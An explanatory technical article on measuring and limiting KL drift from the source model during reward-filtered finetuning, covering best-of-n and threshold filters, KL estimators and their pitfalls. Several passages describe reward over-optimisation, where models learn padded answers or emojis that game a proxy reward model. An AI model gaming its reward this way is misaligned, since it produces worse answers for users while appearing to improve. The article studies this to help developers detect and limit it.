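# Using KL divergence from the source model to limit drift when finetuning on reward-filtered data

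## Reward-filtered finetuning, over-optimisation and KL divergence

Reward-filtered finetuning, also called rejection-sampling finetuning, improves a language model using its own output. Developers sample many answers from the model, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring ones. The method needs no answers written by people, and its training step is ordinary supervised learning. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, is harder to run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists credit assignment and variance control among the components of the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

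The method's weakness is that the score only approximates something harder to measure, such as what people would prefer, so an answer can score highly without being good. This risk tends to grow as finetuning changes the model to raise its score, so developers want to know how far it has moved from the original. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

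### One round, step by step

Reward-filtered finetuning starts with a source model, whose answers developers filter. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as this probability distribution.

1. Developers collect prompts, say 10,000 questions of the kind that users ask.
2. They sample n answers to each prompt from the source model. With n = 8 this gives 80,000 answers.
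3. They score every answer with a proxy reward. This may be a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer), a second language model acting as judge, or an automatic check.
4. They select. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, here 10,000 answers. A threshold filter keeps every answer whose reward reaches a fixed level, so an easy prompt may contribute eight answers and a hard one none.
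5. They train the source model on the kept answers, adjusting its weights so that each kept answer becomes more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They may pass over the data once or for several epochs.

The final supervised finetuning step does not use the reward, so an answer that scored slightly higher than the rest of its group counts as much as one that scored far higher. The supervised loss also has no term that penalises drift from the source model, so drift is limited only by the strength of the filter and the amount of training.

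### Over-optimisation

Suppose a reward model was trained on comparisons in which people mostly preferred the fuller of two answers, so it learned to score longer text higher. This does little harm among the answers the source model usually writes, since a 150-word answer is often better than a 20-word one. A first round of filtering makes the answers longer and somewhat better. After stricter or repeated filtering, the model writes 600 words where 100 would do, restating the question and adding unnecessary caveats. The reward is still rising, but the answers are now worse for readers. This is called over-optimisation, which is when selection or training keeps raising the proxy reward while the true quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

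In practice, over-optimisation can produce cruder failures. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement-learning library describes a model that fills its text with exclamation marks or emojis because the reward model scores them highly.

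The length example also shows why distance from the source model matters. Developers typically build and check a proxy reward on answers similar to the source model's, where length and quality go together well enough. On very different answers, the reward model is extrapolating, and nobody has checked whether length and quality still go together. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the practical aim as moving enough to improve the model's behaviour without optimising the proxy outside the region where it is reliable. Distance is only an indirect sign of trouble, because a model can move a long way by learning something useful, and a small move in the wrong direction can do damage.

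### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over answers y, the KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words, it is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the log of how much more probable each answer is under P than under Q. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. With the new distribution as P and the source model as Q, the fraction inside the log is the density ratio, and the KL divergence is the drift.

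A model with only two possible answers makes the arithmetic easy. Asked for the capital of Australia, it writes either "Canberra" or a long paragraph that ends in the same word, each with probability one half. The proxy reward is higher for the paragraph. Developers draw two answers and keep the one with the higher reward, so the short answer survives only if both draws are short, which happens a quarter of the time. The selected data therefore contain the long answer with probability 0.75 and the short one with probability 0.25. The density ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the drift is

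0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is the natural one. With logarithms to base 2 the same drift would be 0.189 bits.

KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. With the source model first, the example gives 0.144 nats, close to the 0.131 with the new model first. The gap widens as the distributions separate. If a model comes to write the long answer 99% of the time, its drift is 0.64 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is 1.61. If it stops writing the short answer altogether, its drift is 0.69 nats and the divergence in the other direction is infinite. The two directions differ because each average is weighted by the probabilities of whichever model comes first. As Lambert explains, a measure with the new model first gives a large penalty where that model puts substantial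 probability on text the source model would rarely write. It gives only a small penalty for dropping answers, so a model that loses half of its source's repertoire in this example has a drift of just 0.69 nats. Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse", so readers need to check the order of the two distributions.

The KL divergence for a whole answer can be hundreds of times the divergence per token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the divergence for a whole answer as the expected sum of the divergences at each of its tokens. A model that departs from its source by 0.01 nats at every token has therefore drifted by 2 nats on answers of 200 tokens and by 20 nats on answers of 2,000. Interpreting a recommended limit requires knowing whether it applies per token or per answer, and how long the answers are. Hugging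 Face advises keeping KL between 0 and 10, and its sample settings cap answers at 32 tokens. If the limit applies to the whole answer, 10 nats is about 0.3 nats per token over 32 tokens, which is a considerable change, but 0.005 nats per token over 2,000.

### Trading reward against drift

Reinforcement learning usually builds the limit on drift into its objective. The model's task is to maximise

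expected reward − β · KL(new model ‖ source model),

where β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. A large β holds the model close to its source and a small one permits more aggressive pursuit of reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(new/source) − reward/β over the new model's answers. Since reward/β is the log of exp(reward/β), the two terms merge into the log of a single ratio, new/(source × exp(reward/β)). Divide the lower half of that ratio by its sum over all answers, Z, so that it becomes a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence minus log Z. The new model has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the minimum lies where the two distributions coincide:

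optimal probability of an answer = source probability × exp(reward/β) / Z.

In the Canberra example, with a reward of 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, β = 10 gives the long answer a probability of 0.525, β = 1 gives 0.73, and β = 0.1 gives more than 0.9999. Keeping the better of two samples gave 0.75, the same probability as a β of about 0.91. Filtering can therefore roughly substitute for choosing β, although with many possible rewards, no single β will generally reproduce best-of-n exactly.

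The solution also shows that the KL penalty cannot separate errors in the reward from real merit. How much one answer gains over another depends only on the difference in their rewards, divided by β. If the proxy overrates an answer by 3β, that answer becomes about 20 times more probable relative to its rivals than it should. The right β therefore depends on how much developers trust the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using different penalty strengths in different domains, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. This may be partly because DeepSeek scores reasoning tasks with fixed rules rather than a learned reward model.

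### The drift of the data and the drift of the model

In reward-filtered finetuning, both the selected data and the finetuned model can drift from the source model. The filter determines the selected data's drift before training starts, and developers can often calculate or bound it without running the model again. For best-of-n, for example, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the reward. Developers have to measure the finetuned model's drift.

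With unlimited data and perfect training, the finetuned model would drift from the source model exactly as far as the filtered data does. Lambert shows that the supervised loss equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model, called forward KL, plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the filtered distribution exactly. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, some of which increase the model's drift and some of which reduce it.

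Training on a finite sample can move the model further from the source than the filter accounts for. If developers keep only eight answers from the Canberra example, there is a 10% chance that all eight are long. A model that fits them perfectly never writes the short answer, and it has drifted by 0.69 nats, compared with the 0.13 nats the filter accounts for. The problem is worse for real prompts, because the number of possible answers is enormous and the data usually contain only one or a handful of kept answers per prompt. Training for several epochs on the same answers can concentrate probability on their particular wording, an effect that can't be predicted from the filter.

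Imperfect fitting often reduces drift instead. A low learning rate, or a method that changes only a small share of the weights, may keep the model from fully matching the selected data. If it writes the long answer 60% of the time instead of 75%, its drift is only 0.02 nats. The model also uses the same weights for all prompts, so a behaviour learned in training, such as writing at length, can spread to prompts outside the training data. The model's drift can therefore be higher or lower than that of the selected set.

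### Estimating a finetuned model's drift

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate the model's drift from samples. They sample answers from the finetuned model to a set of prompts, preferably including some that were not in the training data. They then run both models over each answer and add up the token log probabilities to get the answer's log probability under each model. The difference between the two sums is the log ratio for that answer, and the average over answers is the estimate. Lambert gives code that does this in a few lines. The calculation requires no training and one pass of each model over the text.

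The answers must come from the finetuned model, because averaging over the filtered training set doesn't measure that model's drift. Suppose the Canberra model has overshot and now writes the long answer 90% of the time. Its true drift is 0.37 nats, but the average log ratio over fresh answers from the filter, three quarters of them long, is 0.04. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states the same condition for the library's own KL function. On tokens from any other source, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

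Plain log ratios are noisy. Many of them are negative, because the finetuned model will often write something that the source model found slightly more probable, and the positive and negative values have to cancel before the small average appears. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, proposed an estimator with less noise. Let r be the source model's probability for a sampled answer divided by the finetuned model's probability. The plain log ratio is then −log r, and Schulman's estimator is

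r − 1 − log r.

r averages exactly 1 over samples from the finetuned model, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the estimate's expected value. The estimate is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1. Schulman compared it with the plain log ratio and with half the squared log ratio, on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL divergence he knew. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, as a multiple of the true value.

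| Estimator | Bias at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Spread at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log r | none | 20 | none | 2 |
| ½(log r)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| r − 1 − log r | none | 1.42 | none | 1.7 |

Schulman's estimator loses most of its advantage over the plain estimator by the time the KL divergence reaches half a nat. The Canberra model behaves in much the same way. When it writes the long answer 60% of the time, the spread of Schulman's estimator is about one thirty-sixth of the plain estimator's. At 90%, the spread is slightly larger than the plain estimator's.

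Schulman's estimator can do much worse on a real language model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write positive film reviews, using a method based on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. For estimates from one sample per prompt, plain log ratios gave a KL divergence of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large spread came from rare samples, often negative reviews, that were far more probable under the model before training than under the trained model. For these samples r is huge, so a few of them dominate the average. The estimator is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low value here to numerical instability.

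Their own method also uses sampled answers, but reduces the randomness in the estimate. At each position in an answer, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, using the probabilities of the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. Summing over positions gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative. On the film reviews, the estimate was 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and it took little extra computation. This looks like the better default for measuring a finetuned model when the full token probabilities are available. Otherwise, plain log ratios over many samples are safer than Schulman's formula applied to whole answers, at least once the drift reaches several nats.

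### Errors from sampling settings and answer length

All these estimators assume that developers score answers with the same probabilities used to generate them. Common sampling settings break this assumption, including temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling. If the overshot Canberra model generates at a temperature of 0.5, it writes the long answer almost 99% of the time. Scoring those samples with the model's ordinary probabilities gives a drift of 0.56 nats instead of 0.37. Temperature also affects the drift calculated for the selected set. When developers draw the candidate answers at a low temperature, they measure the filter's drift from the sharpened source model, which leaves out the effect of the sharpening itself.

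Truncated sampling, which removes improbable tokens before each draw, can make the KL estimate negative, although a true KL divergence never is. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the source model gives a token probability 0.6 and the finetuned model gives it 0.4, which is still its highest probability for any token. With k = 1, the finetuned model always produces this token, so the log ratio is always ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 and the estimate is negative. Hugging Face warns of this, and of minimum-length settings, which prevent the model from ending an answer early even when that was by far the most probable choice. In reinforcement learning, a negative estimate turns the KL penalty into a bonus, and pushing the estimate below zero may be easier than earning real reward.

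Setting negative log ratios to zero removes the negative values but not their cause. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for this kind of training, does this, and that it reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it. For the overshot Canberra model, clipping whole answers would raise the estimate from 0.37 to 0.53 nats. A better fix is to sample without truncation when measuring drift, as Hugging Face recommends for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes another, in which the training software records which tokens the truncation removed and applies the same restriction when it scores the answer. DeepSeek also found that the fast software that generates answers can differ in its details from the training software, which is a reason to score both models with the same program.

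Changes in answer length can make KL figures misleading even when the sampling is sound. If finetuning doubles answers from 200 tokens to 400 while the divergence stays at 0.01 nats per token, drift per answer rises from 2 nats to 4 but drift per token does not change. If the reward favours length, a chart of drift per token would miss the most important change. A cap on answer length similarly hides drift, because it excludes any divergence beyond the cap. Reporting drift per answer, drift per token and average length together avoids most of the confusion.

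### When the estimate becomes a training loss

Some developers also train the model to reduce drift, by adding a KL estimate to the loss and using automatic differentiation. Tang and Munos showed in 2025 that this generally gives the wrong gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. The KL divergence depends on the model through both the log ratio of each answer and how likely the model is to produce that answer. Automatic differentiation holds the sampled answers fixed, so it captures only the dependence through the log ratio.

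The plain log ratio has an expected gradient of zero, so penalising it adds noise without limiting drift. Schulman's estimator gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the source model first. That gradient comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which was included only to reduce noise. Half the squared log ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its expected gradient is correct when the samples come from the current model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix already used in the open-source training library verl, which reports the value of Schulman's estimator but uses the gradient of half the squared log ratio.

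Using the correct gradient matters more in practice when the model is far from the one it is compared with. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, once with a correct gradient and once with the gradient from Schulman's estimator, and the two runs reached similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest that this is because the two directions of KL are nearly equal while drift is small. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from its target, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the gradient from Schulman's estimator made little progress.

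*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of placing the KL penalty when training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, which gives a correct gradient, kept training stable, while using the same estimator in the loss made it unstable. Schulman's estimator gives a biased gradient in both places, but training collapsed only when it was subtracted from the reward and was stable when it was in the loss. The configuration with the correct gradient still produced better models, both on problems like those in the training set and on other tasks.

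Reward-filtered finetuning in its basic form avoids this problem because developers only read the KL estimate and never differentiate it. The problem returns if they add a KL penalty to the supervised loss. The training answers also came from the filtered source model, so neither the squared log ratio nor Schulman's estimator, computed on them, gives the gradient of the finetuned model's drift. Computing the exact divergence at each token of the kept answers does give a correct gradient, but for a slightly different quantity. This penalty limits how far the model's next-token probabilities move along text that passed the filter, but it doesn't measure how far they move once the model starts to write something else.

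## How far selection alone moves the data

Developers can often calculate the drift of the selected data from just the number of answers they drew or the share they kept. The calculation is simplest for best-of-n, because the winner of each group depends only on the answers' ranking by reward.

### The best-of-n formula

For a given prompt, an answer's quantile, u, is the share of the source model's output that has a lower proxy reward. An answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the model writes for that prompt. We assume for now that no two answers tie and that each answer has negligible probability.

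1. A fresh answer from the source model is equally likely to fall at any quantile, so its density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. Dividing the winner's density by the source model's density of 1 gives the density ratio, which is also n·uⁿ⁻¹.
4. The drift is the average log of this ratio over winners, or log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). The average of log u over winners is −1/n.

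The drift is therefore

KL(best-of-n ‖ source) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 8, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes eight times as probable, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as probable. Answers below about the 74th percentile become less probable, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as probable.

| n | Drift (nats) | KL with the source model first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
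| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 4.92 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |

Drift grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao, explains the formula by comparing best-of-n to taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which alone would give log n. The post calculates that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000, so best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation.

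The right-hand column follows the formula n − 1 − log n, which Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives as a bound on the divergence in the opposite direction. It grows almost in proportion to n because best-of-n nearly eliminates the lower-ranked answers, and this direction penalises that heavily. At n = 64, a median answer becomes about 10¹⁷ times rarer, even though the drift is only 3.17 nats.

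### Repeated answers and the correction to the formula

For several years, researchers treated the formula as the exact drift of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that did so, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation. Hilton and Gao had attached the condition that each individual answer has probability zero, but a language model gives a positive probability to any answer it can produce. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

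Their counterexample has the same structure as the Canberra example, with two equally likely answers, one of which has the higher reward. The worse answer survives only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The exact drift is

log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Since h is never negative, the drift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. By n = 16 the better answer wins almost every time, and further draws change nothing. The formula keeps rising regardless.

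| n | Formula (nats) | True drift, two answers (nats) | Beirami and colleagues' estimator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula overstates drift because it treats every quantile as a separate answer. An answer with source probability 0.5, for example, occupies half of the quantile range. The formula assigns a higher density ratio to the top of that half than to the bottom, but the answer has only one ratio, which is the average over the half. Averaging the ratio in this way cannot increase the KL divergence, so the true drift never exceeds the formula's value.

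The formula overstates drift by an amount that depends on how often answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that this amount is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, this bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats too high. Developers can therefore check the formula by counting duplicates among their samples. They will usually find very few when answers are several sentences long and sampled at ordinary temperatures.

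The formula is loose when answers are short or near-certain. If the highest-reward answer has source probability ε, the drift cannot exceed log(1/ε), and the gap between the formula and the actual drift grows roughly as log(nε) once n is well above 1/ε. Drift may also level off and then rise again as n increases. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible answers, where the best had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four were about equally likely. The drift settles near 1.4 nats once selection reliably picks the best of the four common answers, and climbs towards 9.2 nats only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear.

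The formula also overestimates drift when rewards are tied, even if every answer is long and unique. Suppose a judge only passes or fails answers, and half of the source model's answers pass. Best-of-64 almost always returns a passing answer, but it chooses among passing answers just as the source model would. Its drift is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. For a judge with a ten-point scale, developers can calculate the drift from the share of source answers at each score. If a score covers the quantiles from a to b, selection multiplies the probability of each answer with that score by (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a). The drift is the average log of this factor over the selected answers, and it cannot exceed the log of one over the share of source answers with the top score.

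### Estimating the drift from the winner's probability

When some answers repeat, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the winner's probability under the source model. Call that probability ε, and let A = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that such an answer appears at least once among n draws. The estimate is

(1 − A) · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + A · log(A/ε).

The second term treats the winner as the best possible answer, which wins whenever it appears. The first term applies the original derivation to the remaining quantiles. For a long answer, ε is tiny and the estimate nearly matches the formula. For a near-certain answer, the estimate approaches log(1/ε). Developers average the estimate over many prompts, and the only extra computation is scoring the winners with the source model.

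The estimate is never negative and never exceeds the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true drift. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. Developers who want a guarantee can instead use the average of log(A/ε), which is a proven upper bound but is too high by up to (n − 1)/n when answers are rare. They can then take the smaller of that average and the formula. The proposed estimator can also be noisy when winning answers to the same prompt have very different source probabilities, as in the five-answer case.

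Beirami and colleagues tested the estimator on Google's 9-billion-parameter open model, Gemma 2, using four prompts they describe as cherry-picked. They selected answers first by their log probability under the source model and then by brevity. On the two prompts with the most predictable answers, one of which asked for the capital of France, the formula's value was too high even at n of about 20. The estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound calculated from 100 samples. The correction therefore matters for short factual answers from a real model, but four chosen prompts are weak evidence of how much it would lower the average for a typical training set.

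The estimator does not correct for tied rewards, because its derivation assumes that no two answers have the same reward. For a long answer that passes the pass-or-fail judge, it would give about 3.17 nats at n = 64, when the true drift is 0.69. When scores are coarse, calculating the drift from score shares is more accurate and requires no model probabilities.

### Threshold filters

The drift of a threshold filter is easier to derive. If a share w of the source model's answers to a prompt reaches the threshold, each kept answer becomes 1/w times more probable and each rejected answer has probability zero. Every kept answer has the same log ratio, so the average is

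KL(kept answers ‖ source) = log(1/w).

Keeping half of the answers moves the data 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the source model, keeping an eighth moves it 2.08, and keeping one in a hundred moves it 4.61. The result is exact even when answers repeat or rewards tie.

Developers must calculate the share of accepted answers separately for each prompt. For example, 50% of answers to one prompt might reach the threshold, but only 0.5% of answers to another. If developers collect one accepted answer for each prompt, the average drift is 3.0 nats, whereas pooling the prompts gives a share of about 25% and an estimate of 1.38 nats. If they instead draw the same number of answers for both prompts and keep all that pass, the average drift per kept answer is only 0.74 nats, because 99% of the data comes from the easy prompt. The hard prompt then almost disappears from the training set, and KL divergence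 between answers does not measure that change.

Developers rarely know w, especially for hard prompts. If they draw until an answer passes, they can estimate the drift from the number of draws, M. Beirami and colleagues prove that the harmonic number

H(M − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of log(1/w), with H(0) = 0. An answer accepted on the first draw contributes zero, and one accepted on the fifth contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 nats.

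The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)ᵏ. The expected sum is therefore (1 − w) + (1 − w)²/2 + (1 − w)³/3 + …, which is the standard series for −log w.

van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, studied the same way of estimating log probabilities for fitting models of human and animal behaviour. They explain why a fixed number of draws is worse. With eight draws per prompt, there is always some chance that none passes, in which case the estimated share is zero and its log is infinite. Adjustments can remove the infinity, but no estimator based on a fixed number of draws is unbiased for every w. Drawing until the first success avoids this, and the variance stays bounded however small w is. The standard deviation for one prompt is never above about 1.3 nats,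 so averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the error to about 0.04 nats.

Limiting the number of draws reintroduces the bias. If developers drop a prompt after 64 failures, their average omits the prompts where the drift would have been greatest.

### Drift at the same win rate

To compare filters fairly, researchers usually hold the win rate fixed, meaning how often a selected answer beats a fresh answer from the source model, with ties counting as half a win. Here the proxy reward decides the winner, so true quality may not have improved even when the win rate is high.

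Without ties, best-of-n beats a single draw from the source model n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best. A threshold filter that keeps a share w wins 1 − w/2 of the time, because a kept answer beats every answer below the threshold and, on average, half of those above it. Best-of-15 and a filter that keeps the top 12.5% therefore both win 93.75% of the time.

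| Filter | Draws per kept answer | Win rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| Top 2 of 16 | 8 | 91.2% | 1.45 |
| Best-of-15 | 15 | 93.75% | 1.77 |
| Threshold at the top 12.5% | 8 on average | 93.75% | 2.08 |

The threshold filter drifts 0.3 nats further than best-of-15 for the same win rate. It raises the probability of every answer above the cut by the same factor and rejects the rest, including those that barely miss. Best-of-n raises probability smoothly with rank, and comes close to the smallest drift possible at a given win rate. At high win rates, the gap between the two filters approaches 1 − log 2, or about 0.31 nats.

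However, best-of-15 needs almost twice as many samples. Beirami and colleagues therefore conclude that best-of-n makes better use of a given amount of drift, while a threshold uses computing power more efficiently. A team that has enough computing power for the extra samples but worries about over-optimisation has reason to prefer best-of-n.

The table also shows that the share of answers kept does not determine drift. Best-of-8, the top two of 16 and the threshold all keep one answer in eight, but their drifts range from 1.20 to 2.08 nats. In a group of eight, an ordinary answer is sometimes kept because the other seven happen to be poor. This happens less often in larger groups, so selection becomes more like a fixed threshold. If developers report only that they trained on the top 12.5% of samples, the drift is uncertain by almost a nat.

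### Sampling the KL-regularised optimum exactly

Filtering can also reproduce the exact optimum of the reinforcement learning objective, expected reward minus β times drift. Developers accept each sampled answer at random, with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest reward possible. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, describe this as a known result. The proof is one line. An accepted answer's probability is proportional to its source probability times exp((r − r_max)/β), and since r_max is the same for all answers, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is source probability × exp(r/β)/Z, the optimum derived earlier.

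In the Canberra example with β = 1, the filter accepts every long answer and accepts a short one with probability exp(−1) = 0.37. Long answers make up 1/(1 + 0.37) = 73% of what it keeps, the same share as in the exact solution. The drift is 0.11 nats, and the filter needs about 1.5 draws for each answer it keeps.

Anil and colleagues point out that this method wastes samples when β is small. If most answers score 5 points below the maximum, the filter accepts about one in 150 at β = 1 and one in 22,000 at β = 0.5. Developers must also choose r_max. If they set it too high, the accepted answers still follow the correct distribution, but more answers are rejected. If they set it too low, answers that score above it are always accepted, as if the reward were capped at that level. Such a cap may be useful when developers distrust very high scores.

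The acceptance rate, the share of answers a filter keeps, gives an upper bound on drift. A filter that accepts or rejects each answer separately multiplies the answer's probability by its chance of acceptance divided by the acceptance rate. That chance is at most 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of one over the acceptance rate, and drift is at most the log of that factor. A threshold filter reaches this bound exactly. The exponential filter stays below it, with a drift of 0.11 nats in the Canberra example, where the bound is 0.38.

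Filters that always favour higher rewards also solve a KL-regularised problem, but for a reshaped reward, which Anil and colleagues derive from the probability that the filter accepts an answer. For best-of-n without ties, the reshaped reward divided by β is (n − 1) log u, where u is again the answer's quantile. Only the rank of the original reward matters, so the top answer gains no more from beating the rest by 50 points than by a tenth of a point. This result helps Anil and colleagues because they train diffusion models, image generators for which the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute. Filtering limits these models' drift without requiring that probability.

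### No answer gains more than a factor of n

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the source model. It can only select an answer that appears among the n draws. If the source model produces an answer with probability p on each draw, the chance that the answer appears at least once is at most n × p, so the chance that it is selected is also at most n × p.

The proof doesn't use the reward, so it covers any rule that picks one of n answers, including an inconsistent or hostile judge. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reaches the same limit by comparing best-of-n with a random choice from the same n answers. A random choice reproduces the source model's distribution and picks each answer in the group with probability at least 1/n. Any other rule picks a given answer with probability at most 1, so it produces that answer at most n times as often as the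 source model does.

The limit also applies to whole classes of answers. If one source answer in 10,000 contains an invented citation, at most 0.64% of best-of-64 answers will contain one, even if the reward model strongly prefers them. The KL-regularised optimum has no such limit that holds regardless of the reward's size. Under it, an answer overrated by 10β becomes about 22,000 times more probable relative to other answers. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which answer best-of-n selects. For the KL-regularised optimum, the same change is equivalent to dividing β by that constant.

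The same limit restricts how much best-of-n can improve a model. If the source model gives a good answer with probability one in a million, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n needs a very large n to match a policy that often gives answers the source model rarely produces. At large n the limit also gives less protection, and they find that best-of-n can still over-optimise the proxy reward.

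Selecting several times within an answer sharply raises the limit on drift. In blockwise best-of-n, developers draw n continuations of fixed length, keep the best and repeat until the answer is complete. Beirami and colleagues show that this limit is the ordinary best-of-n formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For a 200-token answer in blocks of 20 tokens with n = 4, the limit is 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for choosing the best of four whole answers. The density ratio can reach 4¹⁰, about a million. Repeated rounds of filtering and training can also take a model past the limit for a single round.

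Developers sometimes want the density ratio of a single answer, for example to see which kept answers the filter promoted most. If no rewards are tied, they can estimate the answer's quantile u from its rank in a large pool of samples, then estimate the ratio as n·uⁿ⁻¹. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) cautions that this estimate is generally biased for a finite pool. The pool must come from the same model and sampling settings as the candidates.

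### Average source log probability is a different quantity

A common check on filtered data is to average the source model's log probabilities for the kept answers, which takes little compute. A sharp fall compared with unfiltered samples is worth investigating, because the filter may be choosing strange text, or the file may contain answers from another model or from different sampling settings. However, this average is not the KL divergence, and it may rise even as the filtered data moves away from the source model.

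The check uses each answer's probability under the source model but ignores its probability after selection. Drift and the average log probability are related by

drift = fall in average log probability + loss of entropy,

where the fall is measured from unfiltered samples to kept ones, and entropy is a measure of how varied the answers are. Selection usually reduces variety, and the check misses that part of the drift.

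In the Canberra example, the average log probability under the source model doesn't detect any of the drift. Both answers have a source probability of one half, so the average is −0.69 whether the filter keeps a balanced mixture, with zero drift, or only long answers, with a drift of 0.69 nats. The check would be even more misleading in Beirami and colleagues' first Gemma test, which used the source model's log probability as the reward. A larger n selects answers with higher source probability, so the average log probability improves as the data drift further away.

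Answer length also distorts the check, because longer answers usually have lower total log probabilities. Dividing by length removes most of this effect but, as with drift per token, can hide a preference for long answers. For a single round of best-of-n or a threshold filter, the formulas above are more reliable and need less computation. The log probability check is most useful when the data's origin or selection rule is uncertain, because the formulas don't apply then.

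## The gold reward model experiments: when further drift lowers quality

A drift of 3 nats may be harmless under one proxy reward and damaging under another, so researchers have to measure true quality at several distances from the source model. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 with human judges. They used reinforcement learning to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and varied the KL penalty so that some models stayed close to the source and others moved far away. Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted further improvement.

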